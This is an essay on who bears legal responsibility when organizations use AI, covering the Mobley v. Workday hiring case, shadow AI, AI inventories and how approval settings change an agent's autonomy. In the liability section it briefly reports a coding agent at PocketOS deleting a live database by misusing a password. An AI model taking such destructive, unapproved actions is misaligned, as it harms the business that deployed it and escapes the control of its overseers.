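Both the vendor and the employer can contribute to a discriminatory result. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, has gone further than any other lawsuit on the question of who is liable. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and the other plaintiffs claim discrimination based on age, race, sex and disability, and are suing Workday, the vendor, rather than the employers.

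Workday's first defense was that it is not an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could still be liable as the employers' agent, meaning that they had handed part of the hiring over to it. She distinguished software that merely applies an employer's own criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The plaintiffs had alleged the latter. This is the closest the court has come to distinguishing the vendor's AI from the employer's settings, but at that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and she did not decide whether Workday's software works that way.

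In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, for example because a tool can train itself on each employer's workforce, but the judge rejected that objection, according to the law blog Law and the Workplace (2025). Some employers can also turn the features on or off, according to Midpage's summary of the order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The court referred to a single "AI recommendation system" for most of the opinion without defining it, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth. That criticism is fair, since the group's claim depends on there being one system to complain about. But the ruling was only the first of two steps, and courts examine the evidence more strictly at the second, according to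 Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

In June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software uses indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She also ruled that Workday could be liable under California law to applicants outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits such as age or disability, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. That reply does not fully answer the claim, because a model that treats an unbroken work history as a qualification can reject people who missed work due to illness.

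On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that it only supplies the software and made none of the hiring decisions at issue. It says that two different firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer chooses whether to use them and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most people in the group, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

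These are one side's arguments, but they show how hard it is to prove what a screening tool did. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case contains no ages. An employer checking its own use of the tool might run into the same problem.

The hearing is on March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether any of the features discriminates, whether Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent, or whether differences in settings are large enough to split up the group. If Workday persuades the judge that the employers' choices matter most, applicants would have more reason to sue employers, which know their own settings but probably don't know how the model weighs a résumé. If Workday loses, employers gain little, because an organization normally remains liable even when its agent is liable too.

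### When the system acts without approval

In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. The regulator does not accept the distinction an organization might draw between answering for a tool's recommendations and answering for something an AI agent did without anyone's approval.

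However, an organization that is responsible for a breach is not always fined for it. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that authorities can fine an organization under the General Data Protection Regulation only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In a separate ruling that day, the Court held that an organization can be fined for what a contractor does with data on its behalf. So if an agent sends customers' records to the wrong company, its deployer may have broken the law without being at fault, but a fine depends on whether the deployer should have prevented the error. The EU AI Act also includes intent and negligence among the factors that authorities weigh when they set a fine, so under laws like these, ignorance mainly affects the penalty.

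Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people's legal responsibility for their agents or machines depends on which risks they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. They doubt that this approach will keep working, because an AI agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal and its user may not foresee what it will do.

This argument is good for particular actions but weaker for general risks. Nobody at PocketOS, the car rental software company, could have predicted exactly how its coding agent would come to delete the live database, but anyone could have foreseen that an agent might misuse a password that lets it delete everything. Courts will often find deployers negligent if they describe the risk in general terms, but hardly ever if they describe it in detail. The regulator's warning does not settle which description they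 should use.

### What a contract can move

Buyers often try to protect themselves by contract, usually with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose the helpdesk vendor promises to cover discrimination claims up to one year's fee of $20,000, and a rejected applicant wins $100,000 from the firm. The firm recovers $20,000 from the vendor and bears the other $80,000 itself. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the firm bears the full $100,000.

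The indemnity does not change the firm's legal obligations to the applicant, who never signed the contract. It also does not bind a regulator, which can still order the firm to stop using the tool.

Vendors use contracts to shift costs the other way, onto their customers. According to the FTC, some of Rite Aid's alerts carried a notice that "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" lay with the user. Such a disclaimer may protect the vendor against its customer, but it also gives the customer notice that nobody is vouching for the product. The FTC quoted the disclaimers in its complaint as evidence against Rite Aid. The disclaimers also gave the vendors less financial reason to measure accuracy, and Rite Aid, according to the FTC, did not measure it.

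Colorado's new law limits both kinds of clause. When an AI tool leads to unlawful discrimination, a court must divide the fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. A contract term protecting either of them from liability for its own discriminatory acts is void, though both may still buy insurance. A developer may still rely on an indemnity, but only if its customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to, and the developer met its own duties to document the tool.

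Keeping customers informed strengthens a vendor's position and weakens the customers' excuse. From 2027, a developer that announces important changes in public release notes must also notify each deployer directly. If the helpdesk vendor did that and the firm's IT department did not read the email, the firm would struggle to put most of the fault on the vendor. The law does not define relative fault, however, so it is unclear how much an unread email would count.

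### Which standard makes organizations find out?

The choice of standard affects whether a firm investigates its tools. Suppose a proper check of the ranking feature costs $5,000 and would reveal any problem in time to fix it. There is a 10% chance that the feature discriminates unlawfully, and if that came to light, it would cost the firm $200,000.

The check costs $5,000. If the firm is liable whether or not it knows about a violation, skipping the check exposes it to an expected loss of $20,000, so the check is worth buying. If the firm is liable only for violations it knows about, skipping the check is cheaper however large the penalty, because the firm faces no loss as long as it stays ignorant. If it did check and found a problem, it would have to give up the feature or knowingly break the rule.

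The case for strict liability is weaker when most breaches stay hidden. If only one in ten comes to light, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and skipping the check becomes cheaper again. Low detection rates are realistic for hiring software. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for using a hiring tool without the required bias audit, but in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because complaints went to the wrong place, according to Mills. Testing also creates documents a claimant may later obtain, so a firm that expects few complaints might reasonably fear its own test report more than the tool. Connecticut's provision on bias testing reduces this fear somewhat, but its benefit is discretionary, which makes it hard for firms to budget for.

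Strict liability also applies to firms that cannot find out whether their tool discriminates. If the vendor refuses to answer and the firm has too few applicants to test the tool itself, the firm cannot check it at any price, and the expected loss is a cost of using the feature. Although this seems harsh, someone has to bear the loss from a discriminatory tool, and the rejected applicant knows even less than the firm and did not choose the tool. A firm that cannot get answers can also decide not to use the tool, and vendors would probably explain more if enough customers did that.

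A duty to make reasonable inquiries, like the one US hospitals have under Section 1557, falls between the two. A firm breaches this duty by not asking, which makes enforcement much easier. An inspector only has to request the firm's correspondence with the vendor and does not have to prove that anyone suffered discrimination. But if every vendor sends back the same empty answer and regulators accept it, firms will comply without learning anything, and an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected may get no compensation.

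The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin raise a more basic objection to knowledge requirements in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a rule that depends on intention may leave nobody liable once a program replaces a person. A recruiter who deliberately turns away older applicants commits intentional discrimination. If a model has learned the same pattern from past hiring decisions, neither the model nor the manager who follows its ranking intends to discriminate.

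Ayres and Balkin would judge what AI does by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and hold the people and companies behind it to those standards. A company should not owe people less care because it uses software instead of an employee. This approach closes the gap in rules that depend on intent, and it fits *Moffatt*, where the airline would surely have been liable if a call center had given the same wrong answer. The approach does not settle how much checking counts as reasonable.

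Small deployers could fairly complain that an objective standard suits companies with a legal department and data scientists. A shop with eight employees cannot test a ranking model, and a vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to answer its questions. Reasonable care can vary with an organization's resources, as it does for hospitals, but a lower standard for small firms gives their applicants less protection. The law also does not always make such allowances. English courts hold learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, because the person they hit is injured just as badly.

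The other reply is to share the burden with suppliers. Reed and colleagues would keep the user of the AI primarily responsible but give developers and vendors duties that match what each knows, controls and could prevent. Microsoft funded their research, but the proposal does not obviously serve its interests, since as a large AI supplier it would presumably take on some of those duties. The proposal would help the small shop most when the vendor has the missing information. When a risk arises only from how several companies' products work together, it may be that no supplier has that information either, and lawmakers would still have to decide whether the shop or the applicant bears the loss.

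## How does AI come into use without anyone assessing it?

An organization can question a vendor about a new tool only if the staff responsible for doing so know about it. In large organizations, they usually find out through the purchasing process. A department requests software, and specialists in security, privacy and law review the request before anyone signs a contract. But much AI reaches its users without this review.

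### Where a review would happen

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. The researchers started recruiting with their own contacts, and most of the cities were large, so the interviews are better evidence of how AI comes into use without being assessed than of how often this happens.

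Suppose one of these cities wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. In a full purchase, the department describes what it needs, the city publishes a request for proposals, vendors reply in writing, and a committee scores the replies. In one past purchase that a procurement specialist showed the researchers, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The leading vendors demonstrate their products, lawyers draw up a contract, and in some cities the council has to approve it. When the contract runs out, the city renews it or starts again.

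The best time to review an AI tool is before the city signs a contract, when it can still decline to buy. Three of the seven cities had set up such a review. In these cities, an employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and trained IT staff assess the risks and may ask the vendor for changes. In many cities, the ordinary IT review was the only check. It covers areas such as security, ease of use and compatibility, and is usually based on the assumption that software does what its makers programmed it to do. One participant's team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

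A formal review can also go badly. Ontario's procurement agency ran a tender for AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the score and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%. A vendor could score zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still get 437 of the 530 points, when the passing score was 371. In tests during the tender, 12 of the 20 vendors that were later approved produced notes naming a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The evaluators recorded these errors, but the vendors were approved anyway. Without a tender, an organization may not have this information at all.

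### Too cheap to review

Many cities let employees use a city payment card to buy things below a certain price at their own discretion. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these price thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk. Price is a tolerable measure of risk for furniture but a poor one for AI, because a free transcription tool can send residents' personal information to its vendor just as an expensive one can. One IT director recalled an employee using such a tool. Another city spent five dollars on a trial of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images.

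A city can avoid a tender in the same way by accepting AI as a donation. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding any terms about AI.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI by such routes, but the study is based on nineteen interviews and did not count purchases, so it cannot establish a proportion. The interviews show that the gap depends on each city's own rules. In one city, IT staff could not see what departments bought below the threshold until after the purchase. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations, because even a gift comes with a contract.

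An agency that relies on a spending limit to send large AI purchases to its reviewers can't assume that they all get there, because employees sometimes exceed the limit. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined payment cards at 26 of the Australian state's largest agencies. State policy says that employees should use the cards only for purchases under 10,000 Australian dollars. Between July 2023 and February 2026, about 9,350 transactions exceeded that limit, totalling 137 million dollars. The auditors did not say how many of these bought AI, and they were a tiny share of 5.7 million card payments.

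### Canada's national police and Clearview

Free trials played a large part in a case where a police force denied using a tool its own officers were using. The tool came from Clearview AI, a US company that had copied more than three billion images from the internet without people's consent. Account holders could upload a photograph of a face and get back matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

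The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, bought two Clearview licenses in October 2019, and its members also used free trial accounts. In January 2020, the New York Times revealed how Clearview had built its database, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2021). The RCMP at first told the federal privacy commissioner's office that it was not using Clearview. It publicly acknowledged in February 2020 that it was, and stopped in July, when the company left Canada, according to the RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021).

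Investigators learned from the records of the vendor, Clearview, that at least 19 RCMP accounts across the country had run hundreds of searches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). The RCMP had bought only two licenses, so most of those accounts were presumably free trials. It had said publicly that it used the tool mainly to identify and rescue children who were victims of online sexual abuse, but it could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of the searches.

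The officers who ran the searches knew about them, and Clearview had a record of them, but whoever answered the commissioner's office apparently did not know. The commissioner called the denial erroneous and found that the force had no system for tracking or assessing new ways of collecting personal information, which makes an honest mistake plausible. Still, a check of the force's payments should have turned up the two licenses somebody had paid for, though it would not have turned up a free trial.

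The breach of the law depended instead on where Clearview's pictures came from. In the commissioner's view, a federal institution may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully, so the RCMP broke the Privacy Act by using the database, whatever it knew about Clearview's methods. In February 2021, seven months after the RCMP stopped using Clearview, privacy regulators published their finding that the company itself had broken the law.

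The RCMP replied that the act doesn't expressly require it to check whether a supplier obeys the law, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It had a point about the wording, since the commissioner himself urged Parliament to make the duty clear. Its claim that checking would be unreasonable is much weaker, because a police force can ask how a private company got three billion pictures without waiting for a regulator's ruling, and the press had reported the answer by the end of January 2020.

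Warburton (2021) reported for Reuters in *Canada police broke law with facial recognition software, regulator finds* that the RCMP said it accepted the findings. According to the commissioner's more exact report, the force disputed that it had broken the law but agreed to carry out the recommendations. The RCMP also started a program to check new investigative techniques against privacy law and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms before officers use them.

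### AI that arrives after the purchase

A review at the time of purchase cannot assess a feature that the vendor has not built yet, such as the ranking feature in the helpdesk example. City employees described the same problem to Johnson and colleagues. Vendors had added AI to products under existing contracts, and some refused to let cities opt out of new features. Six of the 19 employees described difficulty switching off AI in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for the video meeting service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. The study probably understates how often this happens, because employees could only describe features they had noticed.

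Customers could reassess their software when a contract comes up for renewal, since they can still threaten to leave. But the cities often did not renegotiate their contracts, and leaving is hard when a whole organization runs on the software. Contracts could at least require vendors to announce new AI features. The Audit Office of New South Wales looked at ten agencies that use AI the most or could gain the most from it. Only one had considered what AI meant for its procurement documents and contracts, although the auditors say the agencies' use of AI is growing partly because vendors are adding it to existing products.

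Approval of an office assistant can also cover less than the organization thinks. Ontario's government approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat, and gave them all access in October 2024. Its safety depended on a setting called Enterprise Data Protection, which deletes conversations after a time, keeps Microsoft from viewing them and prevents their use for training AI models. The setting turned on automatically when employees opened the assistant in Microsoft's browser, because the government's system had already signed them in.

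In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario reported that staff had also used the assistant in other browsers, such as Chrome and Firefox. Anyone who did so without signing in to a government account could bypass the protection. The auditor described a risk of exposure but did not report a leak. An official who said that staff were using the approved assistant would have been right, but those staff may not have had the protection that was the reason for approving it. The auditor recommended that the ministry in charge block the assistant in other browsers.

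### Tools that staff bring themselves

Employees can also start using AI by opening a website, with no purchase, contract or update. Security specialists call this "shadow AI" when the organization has not approved the tool. Many of the surveys on it come from companies that sell security or career services, and the results depend on the question asked. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Cueto, 2026) cites the security firm Okta's figure that 52% of workers use AI tools their employer has not approved. The career website Resume Now reported that 76% use "personally sourced" tools. A worker who uses a chatbot of their own choosing with their employer's permission would count in the second figure but not the first.

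*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It found that 58% of employees used AI at work. More used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%), according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on work computers. In the same survey, 44% said they had used AI in ways that went against their employer's policies, and 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used it.

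The 44% is a rough figure because people may not admit to breaking a rule even in a survey, and they cannot knowingly break one they have never heard of. Many employers have no rule to break. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which only 37% of organizations had policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use. The 61% matters more here, because employees who hide a tool know they are using it, but their employer does not. A hospital employee who secretly pastes patients' records into a public chatbot may be breaking a policy on purpose and causing the hospital to break privacy law without knowing it.

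A German survey had a stronger design but a looser question. The economic research institute ZEW and three public research bodies surveyed about 9,800 employees in 2024, as ZEW's *Employees Use AI* explains. More than half used AI at work, most of them informally, according to the survey report, *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)*. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), a later paper on nearly the same number of employees, reports that 64% used AI but only 20% used it frequently.

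"Informally" means that the employer did not introduce the tool, though it may permit its use. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026) reports that 16% of German companies in the information economy and 23% of manufacturers explicitly allow generative AI without providing it. A company that lets its staff use whatever tools they like has not assessed any particular one, but it has the same legal duties as if it had.

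Employers seem to underestimate this informal use. The German industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees about private use of ChatGPT and similar services for work. heise online's *Shadow AI in companies is increasing significantly* reports that 8% believed it was widespread among their staff, 17% believed there were isolated cases, and another 17% were unsure but assumed it happened. The remaining companies, more than half, did not suspect any. But if more than half of German employees use AI and most of those do so informally, then over a quarter of all employees use it informally. Spread evenly, that would be at least five people in a company of 20. Informal users are surely not spread evenly, and the employee survey covered more kinds of AI than Bitkom's did, but it is still hard to believe that most companies have none.

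Ontario's government had network records of its staff's AI use, so it did not have to rely on what people admit. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 of its roughly 55,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. A Microsoft security tool gave 244 of these sites a score of five or less out of ten, which the auditor treated as unsafe. Copilot Chat, the approved assistant, accounted for about 6% of the staff's use of popular generative AI websites. The other 94% went to sites that the government had not approved but mostly had not blocked. The records showed which sites people visited and how much data they sent, but not whether the data included anyone's health card or driver's license.

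Training might have helped, but only 3% of staff had taken the government's optional course on using AI responsibly. An Okta executive told Cueto that bans on other AI tools tend to lead staff to hide their use further. His company sells an alternative to bans, but he is probably right where staff can use their own phones. Providing a good tool is better than a ban alone, though staff in Ontario made little use of even a free, approved assistant.

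### What goes missing from an AI inventory

The obvious remedy is an AI inventory, or register, which records each AI system that an organization uses, typically with its purpose, its limitations and the person responsible for it. In 2025, auditors in New South Wales recommended that every agency have a central inventory. A year later, all ten agencies that the state's Audit Office examined had one.

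Four of the ten registers listed only AI that had gone through the state's official assessment. A manager who reads such a register won't learn about the systems that nobody assessed. The other six agencies recorded all the AI use they knew of. The auditors warned that agencies also need to find out about unapproved tools and about AI that outside companies use on their behalf.

Many AI inventories start with a questionnaire to departments. In a government survey, New Zealand's public agencies reported about nine uses of AI each, according to Digital.govt.nz. When the country's Public Service Association, a trade union, surveyed 900 of its members, 94% said their use of AI was their own initiative, the NZ Herald reported. The surveys measured different things, and union members who answer a questionnaire about AI may not be typical. But a department asked about its AI projects is unlikely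 to mention an employee who drafts letters with a chatbot, even if it knows about it.

A system appears on such a list only if the person filling in the form knows it exists, recognizes it as AI and is willing to report it. The helpdesk firm's IT department would not have known the AI tool existed and would have reported ordinary support software. The RCMP would not have known about its tool either, since it gave a wrong answer even when a regulator asked about a single named product.

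Kuehnert and colleagues recount that the US agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's 2018 study knew they were using these systems but not how the systems worked. An inventory would have listed those systems, probably with several details missing. Today an organization's inventory may also leave out some systems entirely.

Other records can fill some of the gaps, though each has a blind spot of its own.

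| Source for the inventory | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to departments | Systems that somebody chose and recognizes as AI | Embedded AI, tools that staff hide |
| Payment and card records | Paid tools, however cheap | Free trials, gifts, features added to existing software |
| Network records | Visits to AI websites from work computers | Personal phones, AI inside approved products |
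| Questions to vendors | Embedded AI, if they answer fully | Vendors that nobody thinks to ask, how staff use the product |

An organization that combined these sources would find far more of its AI use than one that relied on a questionnaire. Ontario's network records revealed hundreds of websites that no department would have listed, and payment records might have prevented the RCMP's denial. One city that Johnson and colleagues studied reviews AI through its central purchasing system, and an employee there was "pretty confident" of catching any AI that comes through. She is probably right about new purchases, but features added by updates and websites that need no purchase never go through that system.

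Small organizations would struggle to do all of this, and the list goes out of date with each release. Even a complete list of products would not be enough, because many of the legal duties depend on how a product is used. The helpdesk firm could list its software correctly, including the ranking feature, and not know that a manager had used that feature on forty applicants. To find out, the firm would need an inventory with a row for each use of a product, and someone would have to ask the manager or check the software's logs after the use had begun.

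## Why is it hard to tell how independently a purchased agent acts?

Even a complete inventory of an organization's AI uses would need to record how much each system does without a person. That record is hard to keep accurate for AI agents, because an agent's independence depends on settings that the customer's staff can change in a minute and on access that they may not know they have given.

### Five levels

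Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sets an agent's level by what the user still has to do. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that is asked at each one to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

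| Level | Role of the user | What happens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, and summarizes a report if the user asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice, such as which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause it, but not take over. |
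| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, for example because it needs a password, or until an action needs the user's consent. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can only read its activity log or press an emergency stop. |

The agent has the same model and the same tools in every row, so whoever designs it or sets it up chooses its level of independence. A test of what the agent can do will not reveal that choice.

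Levels 4 and 5 can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. If an employee approves two hundred actions an hour without reading them, the agent is officially at level 4 but has about as much freedom as it would at level 5.

A level number also means little without the name of its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and measures, includes another scale on which level 3 means equal collaboration between a human and an AI. That would be roughly level 2 on the scale above, where a level 3 agent is already in charge of the work. A vendor could truthfully advertise a "level 3" agent and leave a customer expecting more human involvement than the product has.

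### One product at several levels

Suppose a firm buys an agent to answer customers' emails. If the agent can only search the firm's help pages, the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. If the firm also lets it change the order database, it can cancel an order. The approval settings determine whether an employee sees the cancellation before it goes through. The trigger, meaning the event that starts a run, determines whether anyone is present. An employee who starts the agent by typing a request is at the screen, but an agent that starts whenever an email arrives may run overnight with no one there.

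Customers can run the same product at different levels of autonomy, and a single customer can use several. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, rates Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at levels 1 to 4. In "plan mode" it resembles a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, it can take several steps without asking. ChatGPT is at level 1 in an ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 when it does "deep research".

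Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level at which each can operate. A certificate would apply only to one model with specific prompts and tools in a specific environment. For example, giving the agent a new tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate. This limit is sensible, but it would leave many buyers without a valid certificate, because customers often connect tools after the purchase and the developer, who would hold the certificate, may never hear about them.

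It is also unclear how the independent body should measure an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually adding human involvement until it reaches a pass mark. An agent that needs less help gets a higher level. But an agent that acts without asking for help and gets the task wrong, which is the kind a compliance officer would most want to know about, would receive a low autonomy rating because it needed help to succeed.

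*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code, the program that runs the agent, instead. This avoids the cost and danger of running the agent on real tasks. But buyers usually can't do this because 23 of the 30 products in the index are fully closed source. The vendor's code also wouldn't show how the buyer had set up the product.

### What vendors publish about their agents

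The index is the most detailed public comparison of such products. From 95 candidates, the researchers chose 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a web browser, and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own work. They filled in 45 fields for each product, such as which actions need approval and how a user can stop the agent. They used only information that was public as of December 31, 2025, and did not test how the agents behave. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 products.

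On the enterprise platforms, agents have much more autonomy in use than during set-up. Employees building an agent choose its triggers, actions and limits, with the platform's AI helping at autonomy level 1 or 2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a database changes. The researchers name six platforms where this happens, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. A buyer who sees only a demonstration of the set-up screen could therefore underestimate how independently the agent will act.

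These ratings describe the most capable agent that a customer could readily build on each platform. The researchers had no data on how customers configure their agents, and many firms may run them far more cautiously. But a firm that doesn't know its own settings can't rule out that its agent operates at the upper end of the range.

For 12 of the 30 agents, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reach their rate limit, the cap on how much they may use the product. A firm could learn from such a notice that its agent had been used heavily, but not what the agent had done. For many of the enterprise platforms, the public documentation did not make clear whether customers could follow individual runs.

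There was even less information on safety. The researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields, which cover topics such as built-in limits, internal test results and outside testing. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of fields with no public information, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. According to the AI Agent Index website, only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

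Four products had their own system cards, which are developers' reports on a system's risks and how they tested for them. All four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) come from companies that train their own models. Other vendors can cite the report on the model they build on, but it does not cover the tools and permissions that the vendor or the customer has added.

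Vendors may give paying customers safety information that they do not publish. The index uses "none found" where the researchers saw no public information, and "none" where they confirmed that something does not exist. If a vendor shows its test results to customers under a confidentiality agreement, the index would record "none found". An empty field therefore does not establish that the vendor skipped the tests or that its customers are uninformed. But because these fields are empty, a firm cannot compare the products before it contacts the vendors, and outsiders affected by an agent cannot look the answers up.

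Customers may not receive all the missing information even after paying. Some of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed admitted to withholding their methods from government buyers. Settling the question would require collecting the information customers receive before and after they sign, which the index did not attempt. Its information is also almost a year old, and some vendors have probably published more since.

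### HubSpot Breeze, step by step

One of the index's case studies is Breeze, a set of agents from HubSpot, which sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer records. HubSpot's help pages, most of them newer than the index, show how a customer sets up an agent.

An administrator first switches on HubSpot's AI features. An employee with permission to build agents then describes the agent's role and goal in ordinary language. According to HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*, updated in July 2026, the employee also chooses whether the agent may browse the web, read or change customer records, or connect to systems outside HubSpot.

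Staufer and colleagues described Breeze's focus on internal databases and tools as a natural sandbox, meaning that its agents had little effect on the outside world. That is no longer safe to assume, because HubSpot now lets customers build workflows, which are chains of automated steps, that start from a Slack message and act in other programs such as Google Sheets.

The next choice is whether the agent needs approval to act. By default, a user must review what the agent proposes before it uses a tool that takes action, such as creating a note or assigning a task. Someone can turn this off in the agent editor, according to HubSpot's developer documentation, updated in March 2026. In the test version described there, an agent cannot ask the user for missing information once it has started. Approval may then be the only time a person is involved, so switching it off would take the agent from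 level 4 straight to level 5.

The customer also decides who can edit the agent. By default, every user can run it, but only top-level administrators can edit it. Another option lets any user edit it, so a salesperson might be able to change how it works without asking anyone.

Finally, the customer can put the agent into a workflow. HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* explains that the workflow starts the agent whenever certain conditions are met, up to 500 times a day, and can use the agent's output to update records or choose the next step. Staufer and colleagues put agents that start automatically at level 5 and note that they can run in the background without approval. A firm might therefore lose its approval step just by moving an agent from a chat window into a workflow.

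No single company has all the information about how the agents work and how they are used. HubSpot knows how its platform turns the customer's instructions into prompts, but it can't anticipate every process in which customers will use the agents. The customer knows its own process but can't inspect the OpenAI model, which HubSpot selects automatically. The security firm PacketLabs has tried to break into the system on HubSpot's behalf, but the index found no published method or results. It also found no documented way to stop a running agent.

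HubSpot advertises Breeze with "clear guardrails, approvals, and visibility every step of the way". The mention of approvals fairly describes the default settings, but customers can switch approvals off. If a compliance officer at a company that has done so copies the sentence into a risk assessment, the assessment will overstate how much approval the company's agent needs.

Still, HubSpot's customers can see the approval setting. Somebody at the customer chose it, so the compliance officer could ask that person or look at the agent's settings. By contrast, the customer can't look up a fact like the model's training data anywhere. When people don't know how independently an agent acts, it is often because they don't know what a colleague has done, and the vendor couldn't fix that by disclosing more.

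### A refund agent after one change

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that customer service agents commonly look up orders, process refunds and pass difficult cases to a person. A hypothetical online shop in the EU buys one. In January, the agent reads each refund request, checks the order against the shop's policy, and drafts a refund or a refusal. An employee approves or corrects the draft, and the agent carries it out. The shop's compliance officer writes all this down and files it.

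In December, with requests piling up after a sale, the support manager switches off the approval requirement. The agent now sends refunds and refusals by itself. The vendor, model, contract and purpose are the same as before, so the shop's AI inventory still looks correct, but several statements in the compliance file are now false.

| The file states | Since the change |
|---|---|
| The agent runs at level 4. | It handles refunds at level 5. |
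| An employee checks every refund before the shop pays it. | Nobody checks any of them. |
| The agent recommends and an employee decides. | The agent's output is the decision. |
| The shop makes no fully automated decisions about customers. | It makes them every day. |
| Whoever prepares a payment cannot also approve it. | The agent prepares the payment and nobody approves it. |
| In the trial, 1 in 300 customers received a wrong decision. | The trial measured the agent and the employee together, so the figure no longer applies. |

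The last row can hide a large change. Suppose the shop receives 300 requests a day and 2% of the agent's drafts are wrong, which makes six bad drafts. The employee used to catch five of them, so one wrong decision reached a customer each day. Now all six reach customers. Over 30 days, that is 180 wrong decisions instead of 30, though the agent is as accurate as it was in January.

Some false statements in the file don't break the law. Refusing a refund that the law guarantees might be serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, but refusing a 15-euro goodwill payment almost certainly would not. If the shop also promises in its published privacy notice that a person makes every decision, it is breaking its own policy in both cases. The breach is unwitting as long as the support manager doesn't know what the file and the notice contain and the compliance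 officer doesn't know about the setting.

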